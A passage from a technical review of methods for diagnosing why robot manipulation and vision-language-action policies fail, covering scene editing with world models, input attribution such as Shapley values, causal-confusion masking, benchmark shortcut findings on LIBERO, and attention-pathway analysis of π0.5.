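Singh and colleagues tested their method on scenes with moved objects. It uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change when an agent acts. They trained a second world model on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the scene before an action from the action and the scene after it. When a user says what the agent should have done, the reverse model generates the scene in which the agent would have expected to do it.

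They assigned 70 people at random to two groups. Both saw the video and the four snapshots, and one group also saw a drawing of the expected scene beside each snapshot. The table gives the share of people who named both the object and what had happened to it:

| What had changed | Without the expected scene (33 people) | With the expected scene (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An essential object had moved | 33.3% | 86.5% |
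| An essential object was missing | 42.4% | 83.8% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 27.3% | 62.2% |
| A non-essential object was missing | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| All four scenarios | 26.5% | 64.9% |

This is cleaner evidence than the study by Peng and colleagues provides, because different people saw the two versions. All the differences were significant, and the extra pictures did not noticeably slow people down.

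In the scenario most similar to the coffee arm and its vase, the agent failed because an object irrelevant to the recipe was missing. One of 33 people worked this out unaided, and 10 of 37 did with the pictures. People may not suspect an object that has nothing to do with the task, even when they can see that it is missing.

Singh and colleagues made the problem easier by deliberately overfitting each agent to a single fixed layout. The agent's expected scene was essentially that layout, and any difference from it was the change the researchers had made. An arm trained in hundreds of kitchens has no single expected scene. Also, the reverse model predicts the expected scene from past experience, whereas DFA runs the policy in the edited scene to see what it does.

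### Editing photographs of real scenes

DFA's editor worked on simple simulated pictures. Image generators can now make similar changes to photographs from a robot's cameras. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to predict which changes would reduce the performance of two policies that grasp objects with a real arm.

RoboART, a system from Majumdar and colleagues, takes photographs from the start of ordinary episodes and edits them on written instructions, such as turning the table blue or adding a person beside it. A vision-language model picks the most faithful of four attempts or discards them all. RoboART then feeds the edited photographs to the policy and measures how far the policy's internal representation of each one is from its representations of familiar scenes. A photograph counts as anomalous if this distance exceeds a threshold,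 and the predicted success rate is the share of photographs that are not anomalous. The researchers set the threshold so that the prediction for ordinary scenes equals the policy's known success rate, about 65%. If 90 out of 100 edited photographs were anomalous, RoboART would predict a success rate of 10%.

More than 500 trials on the robot tested RoboART's predictions for 12 kinds of change. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points respectively. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. RoboART predicted this correctly, though people might expect the opposite because the training demonstrations had varied the objects' positions.

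This shows that edited photographs can be used to identify changes that harm a real policy, without a demonstration. But RoboART answers a more general question than DFA does. It predicts how often a policy will fail under blue light, and doesn't explain why the policy failed on a particular occasion. Its predictions are also based on how unfamiliar a scene is to the policy, and a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene.

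Retraining one policy with roughly 100 new demonstrations for each of three conditions that RoboART rated worst raised its success in those conditions two- to sevenfold. Its success also rose two- to fivefold under other lighting and background colours for which nobody had collected data. An improvement after retraining therefore doesn't confirm that a diagnosis named the exact factor behind a failure.

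RoboART's edits sometimes changed too little or contradicted each other. When the system altered the lighting, the shadows didn't change. It edited the overhead and wrist cameras' images separately, so an added object could have a different shape in each view. Editing images also can't test properties that cameras don't capture, such as an object's mass.

### Letting the edited scene play out

RoboART edits only the opening moment of an episode. To see whether the policy would have succeeded, it has to act in the edited scene, and each action changes the next camera images. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, uses a video generator to produce those images. An image model edits the overhead photograph, a version of the Veo 2 video model generates matching views for the other three cameras, and another version predicts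 the following frames as the policy acts. People then watch each eight-second video and mark it as a success or a failure.

The team rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the results. For its best policy, the team had correctly predicted from the videos that an extra soft toy on the table would hurt performance least, a new background would hurt it more, and a new object to manipulate would hurt it most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though over only a handful of conditions, and the predicted rates were lower than the real ones.

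The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the arm went for a banana. In many of the failures with new objects, it steered towards something more familiar. From the lower success rate alone, someone might have assumed that the gripper couldn't hold the new object.

Other recent systems use world models to change the robot's actions while leaving the scene alone. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) alters the actions in successful demonstrations to create imagined failures, then trains a vision-language model to name the type of failure and propose a recovery. Correction accuracy on real robots rose from 19.7% with earlier methods to 81.3%. *WhatIf* (2026) estimates how much better the best alternative action would have done in the same physical situation. If the estimate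 is zero, no action could have prevented the failure, so there is no point in searching for a flaw in the policy's choice. DFA checks for this with the owner's demonstration, which shows that the task was possible.

World models may predict success whatever the robot does, which is a problem for any search for a scene in which it succeeds. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the actions in successful demonstrations and carried them out to see which failed. A model finetuned on the standard data predicted success for about 80% of 484 failures from one set of simulated tasks. On a physical arm, a model finetuned only on successes produced a success-like video for 27 of 30 failures. A search that relied on such a model could accept the first edit it tried, and the owner would see a convincing video of the robot fetching her mug from a repainted table even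 if the robot would still fail.

Training on verified failures reduced the 80% to an average of 38% across four models, and the 27 out of 30 to 10 out of 30. In the simulated tasks, the model that improved most also became more likely to mistake a success for a failure (38% of successes, up from 31%). On another set of tasks, it did no better than chance at telling successes from failures.

A world model that gets the success rate right may still show the wrong kind of failure. *WorldFailBench* checks whether world models reproduce how often five policies fail at planning a task and at carrying it out. Two sets of reference runs had an average correlation of 0.81 with each other, while the world models DW05 and Cosmos had correlations of 0.40 and 0.02 with the reference runs. A world model's video of the arm fumbling a glass mug is therefore weak evidence that the real arm fumbled it. If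 a search identifies the glass as the cause, the owner can check by putting a ceramic mug in the same place and running the robot again.

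## Switching inputs off to see which ones the policy uses

An engineer with access to the policy's inputs can run a similar check without replacing the mug. She can blur the mug in the camera image, withhold the joint readings or delete the instruction, and see what the arm does. Input attribution methods turn the change in behaviour into a score for each input. The scores depend on how much of an input she changes, what else she has already changed, and whether she measures the arm's next movement or the outcome of the whole episode.

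### Nudging an input and removing it

Gradient saliency measures the effect of a tiny change. For an action a and an input xᵢ, such as the brightness of one pixel, the score is

|∂a/∂xᵢ|

A single backward pass through the network gives this score for every pixel, but the score only describes how the policy responds to very small changes in the current input. Suppose the coffee arm steers 30 centimetres to the right whenever a vase is anywhere in the left half of the table. Moving the vase by a millimetre changes nothing, so the gradient with respect to its position is zero, even though the vase determines the route. Real policies can also change behaviour abruptly. In one *WorldFailBench* task, a policy always succeeds with a roller at 0.6 times its original size and always fails at 0.4 times.

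Occlusion removes a whole region r from the observation o and measures how far the action moves:

‖π(o) − π(o without r)‖

When the vase is removed from the image, the arm no longer steers to the right, so the vase gets a high score. The removed region has to be filled, for example with a grey patch, a blurred copy of what was there, or a plausible background made by an image generator (inpainting).

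A high score doesn't mean the policy is wrong to use the region. As in DFA, a person still has to decide that.

### Two changes that are worse together

Testing inputs one at a time can mislead when causes interact. These success rates are invented:

| | Original table texture | New table texture |
|---|---|---|
| Object in its training place | 90% | 85% |
| Object moved | 60% | 20% |

The new texture alone lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points, and the move alone lowers it by 30. Together they lower it by 70, so testing one change at a time leaves half of the drop unexplained.

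Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game, average over every order in which the changes could happen. If the texture changes first, it costs 5 points and the move then costs 65. If the object moves first, that costs 30 and the texture then costs 40. The texture's average is 22.5 and the move's is 47.5, which add up to 70. For n inputs, the formula is

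φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

where V(S) is the success rate when only the inputs in S keep their original state. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The Shapley values split the unexplained 35 points equally by convention, 17.5 to each change. This gives the texture a value of 22.5 points, a difference that no experiment on this policy would produce. An engineer who can make only one repair needs to know the gain from each repair when both changes are present, which is 40 points for restoring the texture and 65 for putting the object back.

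The same Shapley values would also describe a policy that succeeds 67.5% of the time with the new texture and 42.5% with the object moved, where the two losses simply add up. The interaction tells the two policies apart:

I = V(both original) − V(only texture original) − V(only place original) + V(neither)

This is 90 − 60 − 85 + 20 = −35 for the policy in the table and 0 for the other. A negative value means either original condition partly makes up for the loss of the other.

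Shapley values also help with the arm that avoids both the vase and the left end of the table, where removing one cause at a time gives both a score of zero. The route changes only when the second cause is removed. Each cause is second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of one half.

### Running the whole episode again

A small change in one movement alters the next camera image, so it may affect the task much more or much less than it affects that movement. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore calculated Shapley values from complete episodes. It studied OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with four inputs (a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the joint readings and the instruction), on 30 simulated tasks.

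For each task, Kim and Park divided one successful run into three to six phases at points where the arm's motion changed. They treated each input in each phase as a separate block, so they could replace the wrist camera's image during the grasp and leave it alone afterwards. With five phases, there are 20 blocks and more than a million combinations. Rather than test them all, they sampled 128 random orders of the blocks, which takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs.

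In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between phases. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most near the start, and the wrist camera and joint readings gained importance later. A single importance score for the whole episode would not show these changes.

To check the rankings, they replaced the top-ranked blocks and measured how much success fell. Shapley values scored 0.810 (higher is better), removing one block at a time scored 0.780, ranking blocks by the immediate change in action scored 0.670, and a random ranking scored 0.278. The top two methods did not clearly differ, so most of the improvement over immediate changes in action seems to come from rerunning whole episodes. Shapley values did better than one-at-a-time removal when the policy received only the top-ranked blocks (0.104 against 0.017), but both scores were low.

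About 31% of the pairs of blocks from different phases had negative interactions. In those pairs, the later block added 0.082 to the success rate when the earlier one was missing and 0.025 when it was present. Some of this difference comes from selecting pairs with negative interactions, since a negative interaction means that the later block helps more without the earlier one. In fresh runs of 38 such pairs, the average interaction was still negative (−0.066), but the sign was less consistent from pair to pair.

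The analysis has two limits for diagnosing the coffee arm. Kim and Park studied successful runs and left failed ones to future work. Each of their blocks is also an entire input, so finding that the fixed camera mattered would not show whether the laptop or the vase mattered.

### Hiding parts of the image at random

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, score small patches of the image. In each of N rounds, every patch stays visible with probability p and otherwise gets blurred. The policy then chooses an action, and δₖ is the squared distance between that action and the one it chose for the full image. A patch's score is the average δ over the rounds that hid it:

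Sᵢ = Σₖ δₖ(1 − mₖᵢ) / (N(1 − p))

where mₖᵢ is 1 if patch i was visible in round k and 0 if not.

Suppose an image has only two patches, one showing a laptop and one showing a wall, and p is one half. Hiding the laptop gives δ = 0.4, and hiding the wall has no effect. The laptop scores 0.4, but the wall still scores 0.2, because half of the rounds that hide the wall also hide the laptop. Only the differences between the patches' scores are therefore informative, since a patch can have a positive score even if the policy doesn't use it.

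From these scores, Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of the most important patches that lie on irrelevant things such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. They report that this share predicts how well a policy performs in new situations. It could reveal that a coffee arm steers by the vase. But they count the table surface as relevant because the task needs it, so the measure could miss an arm that steers by the table's left edge.

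They measure each change on recorded images, so the arm's later movements cannot affect the score. This isolates the decision at each moment but misses the delayed effects that Kim and Park measured. *ActGaze* (2026) uses scores from such interventions as a training signal to teach a policy where to look during precise manipulation.

### Training a policy to work with missing inputs

The methods so far test a finished policy. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a policy that can work with any combination of its inputs, then searched for the combination it should use. A mask G is a list of n ones and zeros, one for each input, and the policy is

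π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Multiplying X by G sets the hidden inputs to zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a hidden input from a real value of zero. Training draws a new random mask for each example, so one network learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ masks. In the driving example, some of these policies receive the brake light as an input and others don't.

There are two ways to search the masks. In one, the system finds situations where the masked policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. In the other, it runs the policy with a mask for an episode and records the total reward. Both methods then use linear regression to give each input a weight wᵢ for how much it seems to help, and they draw the next mask with probability proportional to

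exp(Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ)

so the search tries helpful inputs more often. It has to estimate only n weights for 2ⁿ masks. If one treats the four success rates in the invented table as outcomes of four masks, the regression gives weights of 22.5 and 47.5, the same as the Shapley values. It also has no term for the interaction.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on simple control tasks and Atari games, adding the previous action as a misleading input. In two control tasks, searching by acting found the correct mask, and after tens of episodes the policy performed nearly as well as one without the misleading input. Asking the expert helped less in those two tasks and did not work on the Atari games.

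The method needs each input number to describe one thing. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of one task so that each number mixed several of them, the final reward dropped from −137 to −145 for the version that searches by acting and from −140 to −165 for the version that asks the expert. Camera images already have this problem, because no single pixel represents the laptop.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that the inputs don't need to be separate. Their system, Causal-ACT, puts a mask on the image features of the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a policy that predicts several actions in sequence at once. In simulation, one robot arm picked up a red cube and passed it to a second arm. Six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed places during training, and the researchers removed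 them for the test.

| Policy | Success with the six cubes | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 89% | 23% |
| Causal-ACT, mask from the search | 96% | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | not reported | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | not reported | 2% |
| ACT, trained on one to six cubes in varied places | not reported | 34% to 91% |

(The text of the paper gives 88% for Causal-ACT without the cubes, but that is the rate at which it touched the red cube. Both results tables give 82% for the full transfer.)

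The masks cover 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 features, but the search ran for only 50 iterations, with one episode each. Fifty outcomes cannot determine 153,600 separate weights, so the search found a mask that worked without establishing which features caused the demonstrator's actions. Part of the gain may come from training with random masks, since even a random mask did better than ordinary ACT.

Chen and colleagues prove that the action is a well-defined function of its causes even if those causes influence one another. But a mask still can't keep the laptop and drop the vase when one feature encodes both.

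The search also has to run in scenes where the shortcut fails. If the six cubes are still on the table, the policy can earn as much reward with a mask that keeps them as with one that hides them. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find misleading inputs without an expert or a reward. Its experiments cover only two simple control tasks, CartPole and Reacher. For the coffee arm, a new starting state might have the laptop and vase apart.

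The most varied demonstrations, which used each number of cubes from one to six equally often, gave 91%, better than Causal-ACT. They required new demonstrations but no search for a cause. Another option is to record where the demonstrator looks. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) trains the network to activate most strongly in those places, and reports large gains in Atari games and simulated driving. In the coffee demonstrations, the vase stood so close to the laptop that the recorded gaze might cover both.

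### Editing distractions out of the camera image

If a policy is sensitive to something irrelevant in the image, one can also remove it before the image reaches the policy. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) presents BYOVLA, which does this without retraining the policy.

A vision-language model, GPT-4o, first lists the objects and backgrounds that don't matter for the task, and a second model outlines them in the image. BYOVLA then blurs each irrelevant object, or adds noise to each irrelevant background, and compares the policy's actions before and after:

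Δ(o, r) = (1/KT) Σₖ Σₜ ‖aₜᵏ − ãₜᵏ‖

Here aₜᵏ is the k-th sampled action at step t for the original image, and ãₜᵏ is the corresponding action for the altered image. In the experiments, only the hand's change of position counted towards Δ. If Δ exceeds 2 millimetres for an object, BYOVLA paints the object out. If Δ exceeds 1 millimetre for a background, BYOVLA recolours the background until Δ falls below that limit. Hancock and colleagues first calculated an object threshold of 5 millimetres from 60 recorded scenes, then lowered it to 2 after a few trials in their own toy kitchen.

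In that kitchen, a policy called Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials with no distracting objects. Adding five distracting objects reduced its success rate sharply. BYOVLA restored it to 67%, but painting out everything irrelevant did not, and neither did choosing the regions with GradCAM, a gradient-based method. Another policy, OpenVLA, dropped from 100% to 60% with distractions, and BYOVLA and painting out everything each recovered 20 to 25 points, or three to four of the 15 trials per condition. The evidence for selective editing therefore comes mostly from Octo.

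BYOVLA gives the engineer a list of irrelevant things that change the arm's movements, which is useful even if she never edits an image, but it can't repair every shortcut. If the coffee arm has learned to avoid the vase and has learned nothing about the laptop, painting out the vase only removes the cue for its detour, and the arm may still carry the cup over the keyboard.

### Ranking scene factors

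An engineer who wants to know which changes in a scene will do most harm can also compare whole edited scenes with RoboART, the predictive red teaming system of Majumdar and colleagues. It measures how unfamiliar a photograph o is to the policy as the average of

1 − cos(φ(o), φ(o′))

over the k most similar familiar photographs o′, where φ is the policy's internal summary of a photograph and cos is the cosine similarity.

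A ranking of scene factors applies only to the policy tested, even if another policy does the same task. Of the two policies that Majumdar and colleagues tested, the one without a motion planner performed worse under blue light and at a different table height, as RoboART had predicted. Lighting and background had a moderate effect on the other policy. In *RoboLab*'s (2026) simulations, by contrast, policies succeeded 90–100% of the time under changes in shadow, colour temperature and brightness, which varied over a 500-fold range.

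RoboLab ranks positions by placing objects at random and looking at where the successes occur. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | success) ∝ p(success | x) p(x)

so if every position x is equally likely beforehand, the successes are densest where the policy works best. In RoboLab, they were densest at more than half a metre from the robot, probably because the arm could reach objects there most easily. Position can therefore rank high as a cause of failure even if the policy has learned no shortcut about it.

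Majumdar and colleagues tested 12 factors separately. The new texture in the invented table would rank near the bottom in such a test, because by itself it causes a drop of only 5 points. Once the object has moved, however, the new texture causes a drop of 40. Twelve factors make 66 pairs, and testing each pair in 20 real trials would take 1,320 trials per policy. Testing the pairs with edited photographs would take less work.

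### Images the policy has never seen

All these methods can show a policy images unlike any in its training data. If the arm swerves when a grey square covers the vase, the cause may be the missing vase or the square itself. Even an unmasked view can be unfamiliar to a policy trained with masks. Causal-ACT succeeded only 2% of the time with nothing masked, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is partly because it lacked training on complete observations. Random masks hide about half the features during training, so the network would almost never have received all of them together.

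Hancock and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why painting out everything worsened Octo's performance. Octo's training scenes contained plenty of clutter, so an edited, empty counter may have resembled them less than a messy one did. The researchers try to limit this problem by editing only the regions that affect the policy.

Replacing an input with something more natural may also help. Zhang and colleagues define their score by replacing a patch's internal representation with the average from the training data, which they say keeps the input within a valid range. But the average of many patches may not resemble any of them. Their algorithm also uses blurred images instead of this average.

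One can also try several replacements and see whether the results agree. Kim and Park replaced camera images with an average image, plain grey, a blurred copy or a noisy copy. The rankings of blocks correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 between replacements, and the three most important blocks overlapped by 86% to 93%. Effect sizes varied more, so Kim and Park rely on the rankings. By their description, though, they always replaced joint readings with their average and the instruction with an empty string, which would make the rankings agree more. All four altered images could also be unfamiliar to the policy in the same way.

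Majumdar and colleagues checked this more directly by giving their predictor photographs of scenes they had physically altered. With these real photographs, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.6 for the first policy and 0.8 for the second, compared with 0.8 and 0.7 with edited photographs. The average error was 20 percentage points for the first policy and 21 for the second, compared with 10 and 19 with edited photographs. Real photographs were no better overall, which is some evidence that the edits were not the main source of error. But the comparison is noisy, because there were only about 20 real photographs for each factor, compared with 100 edited ones.

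Training with masks, as de Haan and colleagues do, gets a policy used to missing inputs. But the resulting policy is a different network from the one that failed, and it may use different cues. So the mask that works for Causal-ACT doesn't show which of the six cubes the original ACT relied on.

The coffee arm's owner can avoid artificial images by taking the vase off the table and running the arm again. But the arm was never trained on the table without a vase, so its route could change just because the scene is unfamiliar. She could reduce this doubt by also moving the vase to several other places and checking whether the route changes with it.

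## A policy that reaches for where the object used to be

Moving an object and running the policy again is also the standard way to test VLAs in simulation. Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which current VLAs often succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test scenes are its training scenes with the objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. A policy that has memorised the objects' positions can therefore score about as well as one that looks for the target object.

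Their own benchmark makes larger changes to the tasks, altering the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They ran three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) for 50 episodes per task. When the positions changed, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded on the Goal group of tasks, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. They also moved an object step by step away from its usual position. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once it was more than 0.2 units away, and π0.5 at about 0.4.

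The arms tended to go to the position the object had occupied in the demonstrations. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the gripper still closed where the bottle had been.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models recall memorised movements and make little use of their instructions. The claim about instructions needs some caution. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report that the benchmark's released code took each instruction from a file name, so the policy received the original instruction even in tests with reworded instructions or changed tasks. On the changed tasks, the program checked whether the policy had done the new task, so a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed. After correcting this, they measured success rates for π0.5 of 11% to 53% on changed tasks, depending on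 the group. These rates are still poor. In the group where π0.5 scored 11%, a scripted robot that knew the objects' true positions succeeded in 90 of 100 trials.

The fault does not affect the tests with moved objects, which keep the original instruction. But those tests do not show what causes the arm to reach for the object's old position.

### How a place becomes tied to a task

Xing and colleagues, who derived the correlation between factors in a dataset assembled from separate collections, also measured how varied such collections are. They used Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. From the first image of each episode they extracted a list of features f with pretrained vision networks, and they defined the diversity of a collection as

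1 / E[exp(−t‖f − f′‖²)]

where f and f′ come from two random episodes and t sets how similar two images must be to count as alike. If every episode starts with the same picture, the diversity is 1. The robot collections scored far below ordinary image datasets. Even DROID, which its makers collected with variety in mind, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The collections also hardly overlapped, whereas image datasets from different sources tend to mix.

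Three policies trained on this data showed the effect in a simulator. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one collection, all three picked up a can of Coke, a task from another.

Overlap between collections weakens the correlation. For two collections, Xing and colleagues prove that it is at most

(4 − K) / (C + 4 − K)

where C is the variety inside the collections, as before, and K runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 4 (everything in common). In the earlier example with four positions for each object, C was 8 and the correlation a third. If both collections use the same four laptop positions, K is 2 and the limit falls to a fifth. The actual correlation in that case is zero, because the laptop's position no longer gives any hint about which collection an episode came from, and so none about the vase.

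More variety can also make things worse. In one experiment, the researchers increased the number of camera viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. The viewpoint then identified the task, and the policy's success in new combinations fell to zero.

LIBERO has the same problem with places. Chen and colleagues describe it with two conditional entropies:

H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 and H(T | s) ≈ 0

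Here T is the task, ℓ the instruction and s the scene. The first means that the instruction almost completely determines which familiar task to do. The second means that the scene alone does too, which holds for every group except Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene. Within a task, the demonstrations follow much the same path. A policy could therefore fit them by finding the named object, or by looking up a movement from either the instruction or the scene.

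Training on more demonstrations of the same kind didn't close the gap between familiar and changed scenes. Chen and colleagues trained policies on 25% to 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations, and the success rate with swapped objects or changed tasks was always at least 34 percentage points lower than in familiar scenes.

### Scene or instruction

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues tested which of these policies six VLAs had learned. A success rate doesn't show where the arm was heading, so they recorded the first object the gripper closed on and counted it as a reach if it was the requested object.

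Their first test, taken from LIBERO-PRO, swaps the positions of the requested object and another object but leaves the instruction unchanged. Five of the models first closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, went to the training position in 121 of 200 episodes and to the requested object in 42.

This shows that the arms went to a familiar place but not why. If the task is to fetch the soup, the arm could be going to the soup's training position because it usually goes there in that scene or because it usually goes there after that instruction. The second test separates these explanations by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object in it.

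Suppose that in one scene the arm always fetched soup from the left. Butter stands at the back of this scene, but it stood on the right in the demonstrations for fetching butter. If the arm is told to fetch the butter and goes left, it is following the scene. If it goes right, it is following the instruction to the butter's old place, and if it goes to the back, it has found the butter. The researchers chose five scenes in which these three places differ.

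| Policy | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues call the behaviour of OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA a scene shortcut and that of the three π models an instruction shortcut. In the first test, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both went to the training place almost every time, but in the second test they never went to the same place as each other.

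The labels describe what each model usually does. SmolVLA followed the instruction in 30 episodes and π0.5 followed the scene in 36, so a single failure of either model could have the less common cause.

### Where π0.5 attends

Neither shortcut explains why π0.5 sometimes reached an object that had moved. Perhaps it could still locate objects by name, so the researchers looked at its attention to check.

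A VLA of this kind splits each camera image into patches and the instruction into pieces of words, and represents each patch, each piece and each action it is generating as a token. In every layer, a token i collects information from other tokens:

Σⱼ αᵢⱼVⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Vⱼ is the information token j can contribute, and αᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The vectors q and k, each of length d, determine how well two tokens match. An attention map shows these shares as a heat map over the image.

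In π0.5, when researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of its name's image attention that went to the bottle's new location rose from 0 to 30%. Averaged over nine moved objects, an object's name attended to the image patches showing it 6.4 times as strongly as to an average patch. When the instruction named something else in the scene, those patches received 1.3 times the average attention, so the effect wasn't just due to the object being conspicuous. In the four other models where this was measured, an object's name attended to its patches 0.8 to 1.5 times as strongly as to an average patch.

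π0 and π0-FAST started from the same vision-language model as π0.5, and in that model, too, the name's attention follows the bottle. The two had already lost this before anyone trained them on LIBERO, during their earlier training on robot data.

So after the move, π0.5's attention is on the bottle while its arm usually goes to the old place. The bottle's new location may be present in the network without affecting the actions, or it may affect them but be outweighed by something else.

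### Cutting one pathway at a time

An instruction can influence π0.5's actions by two routes. In the grounding pathway, as Zhang and colleagues call it, image tokens attend to the instruction, and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the direct pathway, action tokens attend to the instruction.

The researchers cut each pathway by setting the relevant αᵢⱼ to zero in every layer, which leaves the image intact, unlike covering up the bottle. They checked that each cut worked. For example, with the grounding pathway cut, scrambling the words of the instruction did not change any image token.

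They then repeated the first test, in which the requested object has swapped places with another. In two of the five tasks, the swap puts the requested object where another object sat during training, and a shortcut might also lead the arm there. They didn't count reaches in those two tasks, so at most 120 of the 200 episodes could count as reaches. The task success column includes all five tasks.

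| π0.5, 200 episodes per row | First close on the moved object | First close at its training place | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway cut | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway cut | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both cut | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Cutting the grounding pathway reduced reaches to the moved object from 29 to zero, so the actions do depend on grounding. Cutting the direct pathway instead raised them to 64, so that pathway interferes with reaching the moved object. With both pathways cut (bottom row), the arm reached the moved object only four times, which shows that the additional reaches depend on grounding and are not the arm's default behavior without the direct pathway. In the intact policy, the direct pathway usually overrides grounding.

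Damage to the network could explain why reaches disappear when the grounding pathway is cut, but it is a poor explanation for a cut that improves the arm's performance. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct pathway and, in a larger set of runs, in 213 of 250 without the grounding pathway. Either pathway is usually enough there because the object is still where the instruction leads the arm. Tests in familiar scenes therefore would not reveal that the two pathways can direct the arm to different places.

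The direct pathway seems to carry a location specific to the instruction. In another experiment, the image tokens and action tokens could receive different instructions. When both received the request for alphabet soup, the gripper first closed at the soup's training location in 29 of 50 episodes. When the action tokens received a request for something else, that number fell to 9, and reaches for the soup itself rose from 21 to 41. In a scene with orange juice, the gripper went to a second object's training location in 16 of 50 episodes when the action tokens received a request for that object, and in none when they received the request for orange juice.

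Cutting only the object's name out of the grounding pathway removed all 29 reaches, while cutting it out of the direct pathway had no effect (30 reaches). The second result seems odd at first, because the instructions in these tasks differ only in the name. Presumably the other words pick up information about the object in earlier layers, so even the token for "basket" helps identify the task.

Something in the images must also be sending the gripper to the training place, because it still went there in 86 episodes with both pathways cut, when no part of the instruction could reach the actions. The instruction shortcut is the main reason π0.5 fails in the second test, but in the first test the scene seems to contribute too.

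π0 gave a different result. Neither cut produced a single reach in 200 episodes, which fits the finding that its attention doesn't follow a moved object. An observer would see π0 and π0.5 make the same mistake, but π0 has apparently lost the ability to find the object by name, while π0.5 has kept it and is overruled.

### A correction built from the diagnosis

If this is right, strengthening the grounding pathway and weakening the direct one should bring the arm to the object. Zhang and colleagues do this with Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), which needs no further training.

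π0.5 generates its actions by flow matching. It starts from random numbers and turns them into movements in ten steps, each time adding a small multiple of a velocity v that the network predicts. (This is a velocity in the space of possible actions rather than the speed of the arm.) At every step, PSG also calculates the velocity with each pathway cut, and takes the differences:

v_g = v − v(grounding cut)

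v_d = v − v(direct cut)

These are the contributions of the two pathways. PSG then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

where a = 5 and b = 1. Setting b to 1 removes the direct contribution entirely. For v_g, the cut only stops the main camera's patches from reading the names of objects.

In an invented one-dimensional example, positive values move the arm toward the bottle's new position and negative values move it toward the bottle's training position. The network predicts v = −0.3, so the arm moves toward the old position. The prediction is −0.5 with the grounding pathway cut, so v_g is 0.2, and 0.1 with the direct pathway cut, so v_d is −0.4. PSG adds 5 × v_g to the original prediction and subtracts v_d, which gives −0.3 + 5 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.1, and the arm goes to the bottle.

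Earlier methods strengthen the whole instruction by comparing v with the prediction for no instruction. If the two contributions add up, that prediction is −0.1 and the instruction's total effect is −0.2. Adding 1.5 times this effect to v gives −0.6, which moves the arm to the old place even faster. Something similar happened with Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), one of these methods. It improved reaching for the orange juice but reduced reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50.

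On the swapped scenes of LIBERO-PRO's Object group, the unmodified policy reached the requested object in 22.0% of episodes and completed the task in 16.6%. With PSG, it reached the object in 52.6% and completed the task in 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had chosen a and b partly on these tasks, but on episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those used to choose them, PSG still raised the rate of reaching the requested object from 18.2% to 42.5%.

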